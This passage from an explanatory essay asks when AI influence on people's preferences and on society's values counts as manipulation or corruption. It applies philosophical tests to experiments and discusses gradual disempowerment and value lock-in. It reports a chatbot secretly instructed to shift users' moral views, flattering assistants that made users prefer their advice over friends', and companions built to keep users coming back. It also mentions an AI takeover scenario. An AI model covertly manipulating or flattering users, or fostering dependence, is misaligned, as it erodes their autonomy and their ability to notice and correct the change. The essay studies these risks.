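These elements help to identify wrongs that involve no lying. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can truthfully list recent crashes. But not all intentional influence is manipulation, since a maths tutor that never tried to change what its students believe would be useless. And if nobody plans a change or benefits from it, the elements give no reason to call it manipulation, however much it damages the person's values.

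### Preferences with a suspect history

People can also change their preferences without anyone persuading them. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if someone formed it by unconsciously downgrading what she cannot have. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available. He also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. If a woman moves from the country to the city, comes to prefer city life, and changes her mind again as soon as she moves back, she was probably adapting to wherever she lived. If she still prefers the city after moving back, she may have learned something by trying both.

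Elster's idea applies to AI because AI systems affect which options people see. Carroll and colleagues note that a search engine in effect determines what its users can choose from. If a platform stops showing someone local news, she may conclude that local news is dull, even though she has seen no argument against it. But adapting to one's circumstances is often sensible, and Elster's test misses influence that leaves every option open.

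Other philosophers look at a preference's whole history. According to Pettigrew, many liberals follow Gerald Dworkin in holding that people are autonomous if, on reflection, they endorse their aims and how they came to have them. The reluctant adoptive parent meets this condition, since he endorses even the subliminal messages. John Christman offered a stricter condition in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), under which a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational, unimpaired, and free from self-deception.

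Christman's condition rules out the government's campaign, because the man would have resisted it. But it may rule out too much. A boy who fought his grandmother over every piano lesson may grow up to love the piano, and it seems harsh to say that this love is not his own. Christman later put more weight on whether a person feels alienated from a desire when she considers how it arose. The pianist would pass this test, but so might the adoptive parent, so the problem with relying on approval afterwards returns.

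### Weighing past and future selves

Pettigrew proposes a compromise between a person's selves, based on his approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He treats a decision-maker as acting on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. To evaluate an outcome, she multiplies how much each self values it by the weight she gives that self, then adds up the results. On his proposal, a nudge is legitimate if this calculation would favor the outcome it leads to both before and after the nudge.

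In the table, the present self has a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼. The first number in each pair is the value of a childless life, and the second is the value of parenthood. Someone who stays childless keeps his present values.

| | Values now | Values after adopting | Weighted value of adopting | Weighted value of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 and 8 | 4 and 128 | 38 | 12 |
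| Unhappy parent | 120 and 128 | 8 and 12 | 99 | 120 |

For the happy parent, adopting comes to ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, so a nudge towards it would be legitimate even though he currently prefers to stay childless. The same nudge would be illegitimate for the unhappy parent, even though he would have approved of it at both times.

The calculation gives a sensible answer for the unhappy parent, but it can also reward whoever changes people most intensely. The happy parent's later self values parenthood at 128, so his present self would need more than 29 times the later self's weight to reverse the result. A system that could make people adore whatever it had steered them into would pass easily, much as the system in Bob's case gained by changing him so that he gave higher scores. Like real-time reward, the calculation also assumes that the two selves' numbers are on the same scale.

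Pettigrew limits how people may set the weights. They should normally give every self some weight, with more for a self who made sacrifices or will have to live with the consequences, but they may ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Bob could therefore give no weight to the conspiracy theorist he might become. An outsider can estimate a person's weights from what that person says and has chosen before, but often the person has never set any.

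In that case, Pettigrew thinks it matters who is doing the influencing. Other people help shape everyone's aims, so outside influence isn't wrong in itself. But a government that shapes its citizens' unsettled aims abuses its power, just as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He extends this worry to any actor with great power over a person's life, which could include a company whose assistant she consults every day. He makes an exception for aims that people would have chosen if they had thought about it, and accepts statistics about similar people as evidence of what they would have chosen. An AI company has plenty of such statistics, but they may come from people its products have already influenced.

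### The tests applied to four cases

The experiments described earlier provide four cases. On X, people new to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. In Hong Kong, a chatbot had secret instructions to change participants' moral judgements. Chatbots told not to recommend anything still shifted people's priorities for a few minutes. Companionable models left people more interested in AI companionship. All five tests were proposed before these results were published, so applying them to these cases is extrapolation.

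| Test | Feed that changes whom one follows | Chatbot told to shift moral judgements | Neutral thinking partner | Companion that creates demand for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person direct and correct the process? (Ammann) | Partly: she can unfollow accounts but may not notice the change | Mostly not: she can argue back, but not against a hidden aim | Mostly: she leads the conversation | Partly: she can leave but may want to less and less |
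| Is it manipulation? (Carroll and colleagues) | Unclear: partly covert, but no proven incentive to change opinions | Probably: deliberate and covert, though the harm is debatable | No sign of incentive or intent | Possibly, if the developer rewards repeat visits |
| Has she adapted to a lack of options? (Elster) | Only if she loses interest in what the feed no longer shows | No | No | Yes, if she gives up on friends because they seem out of reach |
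| Would she have resisted had she paid attention? (Christman) | Depends on the person | Probably, if she had known about the instructions | Probably not | Depends on whether she would have minded the growing habit |
| Do her selves, weighed together, come out ahead? (Pettigrew) | Unknown | Possibly, if her later self is pleased enough | Not if she makes a lasting decision during a brief shift | Not if everything else loses its appeal |

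The clearest disagreement is over the chatbot with secret instructions. It passes Elster's test because it took no options away, and by Pettigrew's test it could even be legitimate. Yet the secrecy seems to be what is wrong with it. A participant might say that the chatbot raised a fair point about the manager's motives and that she is glad to have heard it. That would be a good reason to keep her new opinion, but it would not justify hiding the chatbot's aim from her. She might have looked harder for opposing arguments if she had known that the chatbot would argue for only one side.

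The case of the neutral partner gets the opposite result. It passes most of the tests easily, because nobody tried to change the user and she could say what she liked. Only Pettigrew's test indicates a problem, and only if she makes a lasting decision before her priorities return to normal. "Illegitimate" seems too strong a word for this kind of accident. The sensible response is to wait a day before deciding, but that would do little to help Elsa.

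AI companions are the hardest case because the verdict depends on facts that the trials did not establish. Nobody has measured the relevant values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user values life with a companion at 55 and life without one at 50, and after a year with it would value them at 25 and 10. She would prefer having the companion at both times. But Pettigrew's weights, ¾ for her present self and ¼ for her future self, give starting a value of ¾ × 55 + ¼ × 25 = 47.5, which is less than the 50 she would keep by not starting. Starting would score higher only if she gave her present self more than five times the weight of her future self.

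Ammann's test, whether people can see, stop and reverse a change, is the most useful of these for designers, because they can apply it without first deciding which values are best. They also need the idea of covertness, since people cannot correct an influence they don't know about, and something like Pettigrew's concern for later selves, to cover harm that nobody intended.

### Judging with altered judgement

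All of these tests require someone to judge, and the person whose values have changed may be a poor judge. Her meta-preferences may not help, because, as Pettigrew points out, they often change along with her other values. Learning the facts may not help either, as with the parent who hears about the subliminal messages and doesn't care. And on Ammann's test, someone could be able to reverse a change but never do so because she no longer wants to.

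One could ask an idealized version of her who has all the evidence and makes no errors in reasoning, as Thaler and Sunstein's full test does. But someone then has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew thinks this should nearly always be up to the person concerned, but also notes that the choice may change her idea of rationality. If an assistant has convinced her that doubting her first impressions is a weakness, correcting her reasoning by her own standards would not undo the damage.

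Dementia offers a partial parallel. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, considers people whose dementia has weakened their attachment to things that used to matter to them. People don't ordinarily decide what is best for someone by consulting values she has given up, but dementia may be an exception because it can impair the capacity to value things at all. Flattery or a slanted feed is unlikely to impair anyone that severely. A user may reason as well as ever about most subjects and be wrong only about how reliable her assistant is, which gives others much less reason to overrule her on the basis of her former values.

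Because such damage is usually partial, she may still be able to apply the parts of these tests that don't depend on her altered values. She can find out whether a company disclosed what it trained its system to do, or compare her opinions with what she wrote two years ago. She can also stop using the system for a while and see whether her new preferences fade, as Elster's woman might by moving back to the country. She learns more if they fade, because preferences that persist could be either well founded or deeply ingrained.

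She is unlikely to do any of this if she sees no problem, so it would help to arrange it in advance. She could promise to review her old values, for example by going through her old notes once a year with a friend who doesn't use the same assistant. A promise to return to those values would bind her later self too tightly, while a review leaves her free to keep every change. But the review works only while she still takes the friend's opinion seriously. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering assistant came closer to preferring its advice to that of friends and family.

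## When change across a civilization counts as corruption

Societies have always shaped what their members value, through parents, schools, religion, print, broadcasting and advertising, so AI would not be new merely in shifting a population's values. Showing that AI shifts them unusually fast would require knowing how fast they usually change.

### How fast values ordinarily change

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart spent decades measuring how societies' values change. In surveys, he asked people to choose between "materialist" goals, such as keeping order and fighting rising prices, and "postmaterialist" ones, such as protecting free speech and giving people more say in government. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in six Western European countries. By 2000, the groups were roughly equal. Inglehart's explanation, which Tomašev and colleagues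 cite, is that people who grow up amid scarcity care more about security and conformity, while those who grow up secure care more about autonomy and self-expression. If people mostly keep the priorities they form when young, a society's values change as older generations die.

That process is slow because, if adult life lasts sixty years, newcomers replace only about one adult in sixty each year. Even if they differ from the people they replace by one standard deviation, the average moves by only about 0.017 standard deviations a year.

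Some attitudes have changed faster. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approve of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, and support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. If each attitude follows a bell curve, and people say yes when they are above a fixed point on it, the average moved by about 0.05 standard deviations a year for interracial marriage and 0.04 for same-sex marriage. These are attitudes, not general values, and many people may have changed their minds by applying an old value, fairness, to more people, but the rates still provide a rough yardstick. If an influence caused a lasting shift in a population's values of more than 0.05 standard deviations a year, that shift would be faster than two of the quickest changes in modern American opinion.

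By this measure, some short-term effects of AI are very large. X's algorithm moved its new users' political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than two years' worth of change. Chatbots moved people's value priorities by at least seven years' worth in ten minutes. But the chatbots' effect faded within the session, and nobody measured how long the effect on X lasted.

Ordinary change has not always been gentle or reasonable either. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 their faith had disappeared from Europe.

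### Whether AI differs in kind

The argument that AI differs from earlier influences relies on four features. A few systems reach billions of people, they adapt to each person, developers select them for engagement and approval, and they may eventually produce culture without needing people to take part.

Most of this has precedents. Three television networks once reached nearly every American home, good salespeople adapt to the customer, and newspapers have long printed what sells. Combining all three is newer. Critics could watch the same television programmes as everyone else and object to them, but an assistant can hold a different private conversation with each of a billion people, so outsiders may never notice a slant that appears in only some of them. This is still a difference of degree, whereas a culture that does not need people would be a difference in kind. Companies could reduce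 the difference from television by letting outsiders test their systems.

### How culture could stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and states without any AI suddenly seizing power. It treats culture as a set of beliefs, customs, values and works of art that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or forcing people to take part.

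Until now, customs have needed people to carry them on, which has limited the damage they could do. Communities with ruinous customs tended to lose out to others, and their customs disappeared with them. People also steer culture deliberately, through education and criticism.

AI could weaken these protections step by step. At first, people adopt it for patience, affection and personal tuition, which are scarce, and for cheap songs and stories. As more of social life passes through AI, avoiding it becomes a disadvantage, like going to court without a lawyer. Once AI systems create, transmit and select much of what people see, ideas that are easy for AI to process gain an advantage, whether or not they are good for people.

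Culture also changes faster, because machines can try out far more versions of a story or ideology to see which ones grip people. Societies took decades to learn about the dangers of spam and online radicalization. They would have less time to learn about new dangers and develop defences, which Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies". Eventually an ideology could ruin the people living under it and still keep spreading, because AI systems could spread it without them.

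In a milder outcome, human culture could flourish but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

Their main example of a pattern that AI helps to preserve is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. What users and journalists wrote about it entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, can take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because people were still both spreading the pattern and correcting it. Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and companies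 now usually modify their products to keep it from reappearing.

The old protection also did little for people without power. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, partly because its survival depended on the success of people other than those it harmed most. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the protection was far from perfect, but their argument depends on it having been strong enough that losing it would make things much worse.

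### Whether people would let it happen

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios of this kind treat society as passive, with each loss of human influence leading to the next and nothing pushing the other way. In the past, people have fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023.

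People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure. Fear of losing control to AI could have the opposite effect, by provoking a backlash that prevents the loss. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform, worldwide slide less likely.

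*Gradual Disempowerment* had already answered part of this objection. It considers why people might not notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and argues that losses in one area weaken resistance in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence governments and public opinion. This is a reason to expect weaker resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička is right that a convincing forecast would have to compare the two forces.

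However, the critique applies to the whole scenario, and it is least reassuring about culture. A weaver who lost his living to a loom knew what he had lost, but someone with a patient and funny AI companion may feel that she has lost nothing. Jedlička recognizes that some people will resist AI systems that seem to restrict their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance, while others will become attached to AI. The paper describes an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and treated them as a source of security while separated from their mothers.

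Jedlička also concedes that the first machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for years before any revolt. The critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence without a struggle, but less reason to think they would resist being influenced in ways they enjoy.

### Bad drift and the end of change

Some writers who worry about the very long run fear that values will change for the worse, and others fear that values will stop changing.

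The fear of bad drift applies even to AI that sincerely tries to help. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can make absurd errors on unusual ones. Some alignment researchers suspect that human values are similar, guiding people sensibly in familiar situations but almost at random in situations nobody has faced. AI could create such situations faster than people's moral ideas could adapt, for instance by giving people vast new powers or irresistible entertainment. An assistant that searched for whatever its user liked most might in effect be searching for flaws in her judgement. If she asked for help with a moral question, it might give her an extremely persuasive argument that was wrong.

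Deliberate manipulation may also be easier to automate than defence against it. It is much easier to test whether a target has adopted the intended view than whether a defence has correctly distinguished manipulation from useful information.

Others consider the problem real but less urgent. People can stop and reason, and human reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those it evolved in. With trustworthy AI to manage everything else, some people might even develop their values in isolation and take control of their resources only when they were ready. One researcher who holds this view estimates that work on value drift does about a tenth as much good as work on making AI try to do what people want, partly because most people seem to have little interest in how their values change. This lack of interest may make the work less productive, but it also makes drift more likely.

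MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) focuses more on the possibility that change will stop. In a passage quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to hot glass that can still take many shapes but may cool into a beautiful or deformed one. The post calls it contentious that society is relatively malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity.

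His later essay for Forethought, a research organization, explains how AI could cause this rigidity. A world government could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, to enforce a constitution. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that the working copies still had the same goals. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that such institutions could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

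A regime would not need this ability from the start. If it could secure ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty, it might never lose control.

Much ordinary change in values happens because new generations replace old ones, and AI could also end this. Leaders might live indefinitely, or people might choose the values of the beings that succeed them. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a dictatorship maintained this way would probably support it, because someone would have designed them to. Even without a dictator, well-meaning parents could stop moral change by making sure that their children share their morals.

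Under the formal definition MacAskill prefers, value lock-in occurs when powerful actors become very unlikely ever to adopt values outside a much smaller range than before. Values could still change within that range.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would be enough to lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that cities, firms and clubs can outlive their members and still change their values, and that software decays even though people can copy it perfectly. Lock-in by conquest would require a power that kept its values stable and also defeated every rival. Checking an AGI against its original is meant to provide that stability, but it works only if people or machines can reliably tell what an AI's goals are. Hanson also doubts that AI abilities will leap suddenly, which would be the easiest way for one power to defeat the rest.

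In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so such an outcome could be as serious as extinction. A civilization could survive but still lose that potential if it became stuck in a state that was both terrible and impossible to leave. In some versions, most of its inhabitants would want to live that way. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future, but preserves humans as humans have preserved giant pandas.

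### How each remedy can cause the other problem

A government afraid of value drift might require every assistant to uphold current values. If it had done so in 1958, its assistants would have defended disapproval of interracial marriage. Tomašev and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a sudden change in the values best suited to society. People whose assistants pulled them only weakly towards their past values soon adapted, while those whose assistants pulled strongly did not.

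If a society afraid of lock-in left everything open to revision, an aggressive movement might abolish the rules that protect debate. MacAskill argues that people therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. He suggests a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which humanity would debate what is good before taking irreversible steps.

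Hanson replies that any power strong enough to protect this reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze the world's values. This is a strong objection to appointing a single guardian, but a weaker one to protections that many separate governments maintain or laws that expire unless people renew them. Those protect less against drift, but one country's mistake need not spread to others.

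### Three standards for judging the result

The simplest standard for judging whether drift is bad is people's present values. By this standard, drift is bad if most people today would be appalled by what their descendants care about. But if people had used it in 1958, today's acceptance of interracial marriage would have counted as bad drift.

A second standard is what people would value if they had learned the facts, heard the best arguments and reflected without pressure. This standard allows for moral progress, but nobody can fully carry out such reflection, and people who start with different values might reach different conclusions. What reflection could reveal also depends on whether there are moral truths, as there are mathematical ones. If there are, a civilization could be badly mistaken even if its values had changed exactly as it wished. If not, people can only use reflection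 to work out what they are already committed to.

*How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that the same change can count as corruption in one ethical system and improvement in another. It adds that working out what people would have valued without AI will become harder as humans and AI become more closely connected.

The remaining standard is whether the process was sound, meaning that people could hear opposing views, try alternatives and change course. The tests for one person's values are similar, but a society can also rely on some members to notice what others miss. If the process was unsound, there is one less reason to trust the new values, but this doesn't prove that they are worse.

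### Fifty years of AI company

Suppose that 5% of adults today would rather spend a free evening with an AI than with another person, and that in fifty years 80% would. People then say they are content, and in surveys they are no lonelier than their grandparents were. By the same calculation as before, the average preference has moved by about 0.05 standard deviations a year, roughly as fast as attitudes to interracial marriage changed. Its speed alone is therefore not enough to distinguish this change from moral progress.

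By present values, the result would probably count as corruption. Most people today value friends and family for more than the pleasure of their company, and would be sad to learn that their grandchildren preferred machines. But they have known only early AI companions, and their reaction might be as parochial as people's reactions in 1958.

Whether a preference for AI company counts as corruption depends on what makes company valuable. If people mainly want someone to amuse, comfort and understand them, AI might eventually do this better than most humans. If it also matters that the other party enjoys the evening, the answer depends largely on whether AI systems have experiences. If they have none, 80% of adults would prefer evenings in which nobody else was really present, however content they were. People might also decide that they want to be needed, and that a companion with no needs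 of its own can't give them that.

Judging the process requires knowing how the change happened. Suppose companies spent fifty years keeping whichever AI companions brought users back most often. People came to find human conversation more effortful, as participants did after flattering AI chats in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, so they practised it less. As more people stayed home, even those who wanted human friends had trouble finding them, and some decided they had never much wanted any.

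Now imagine that people had good access to both human and AI company throughout. Schools helped children make friends, AI companions encouraged their users to see other people, and outside researchers could test what the companions did. Most adults still ended up preferring AI company.

The surveys would give the same results in both histories, but the answers would be much better evidence in the second. Even there, people's contentment would not settle whether the change was corruption. With new generations replacing older ones at the usual rate, about five-sixths of adults would have grown up after the change began, so few would remember life before it. And if AI companions turned out to have no experiences, a fair process might still have led people to give up something important without realizing it.

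The process by which values change is still the best standard to use in advance, because a government could not find out what humanity would conclude after centuries of thought. It could find out now whether companies train AI companions to encourage repeat visits, or whether teenagers who use them still make friends.

### Testing the marks of corruption

People who worry about AI's effect on values have suggested several warning signs. A sceptic can find each of them in a past change that most people now welcome.

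| Proposed mark | In the first history of AI company | In a change now widely welcomed |
|---|---|---|
| Common direction | Most people come to prefer AI | Nearly all Americans came to accept interracial marriage |
| A source indifferent to reasons | Companies keep whatever brings users back | By Inglehart's account, growing up in prosperity led Europeans to care more about self-expression |
| Weakened means of correction | People have fewer friends to disagree with them | After 1945, the Allies banned the Nazi Party and removed its teaching from German schools |
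| Irreversibility | People lose the social skills and meeting places they would need to go back | The United States abolished slavery by constitutional amendment, which is very hard to repeal |

The sceptic concludes that "corruption" is only a name for changes the speaker dislikes. Hanson's doubts about deliberation strengthen this case. He believes that expert debate had little to do with past changes in values. If he is right, a standard that requires good reasoning would make much of moral history suspect.

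Two of the marks do not show that a change is bad. When many people change in the same direction, the total change is larger, but not worse in kind. Mistakes do more harm when they can't be reversed, but people can be right to make some things hard to undo.

It is more informative to learn that a value spread for causes unrelated to the reasons for holding it, because its spread is then no evidence in its favour. Prosperity is not an argument for free speech, nor is an AI companion's popularity an argument for giving up friends. But people can still examine the arguments for a value after they adopt it. Europeans who came to value free speech because they grew up rich could do this, and valuing free speech made it easier. Ord observes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and that it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate.

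This makes the means of correction the most important of the four. In the German example, the Allies suppressed one movement, but West Germans soon had competitive elections and newspapers that could criticize the new order. The end of slavery likewise gave more of a voice to people who had been objecting all along. In the first history of AI companionship, people lose friends who might disagree with them, and nothing else takes over that role. A useful test therefore has to show whether a society as a whole has become better or worse at finding its mistakes, not just whether someone has suppressed a particular view.

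The sceptic's argument also relies on people today approving of past changes, but those changes partly shaped their values. This is Alice's problem on a larger scale. The 94% approval of interracial marriage is therefore weak evidence by itself that the change was an improvement. Better evidence is that the new view survived decades of open argument and that couples harmed by the old rules objected at the time.

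The people harmed by AI companions may be harder to identify, since those who lose most might never have had the friendships they are missing. Comparing countries could help. If countries adopt companions at different speeds, as Jedlička's argument suggests they might, people who move between them can report which way of life they prefer and why. If every country adopted the same companions at the same time, very few people could make that comparison.
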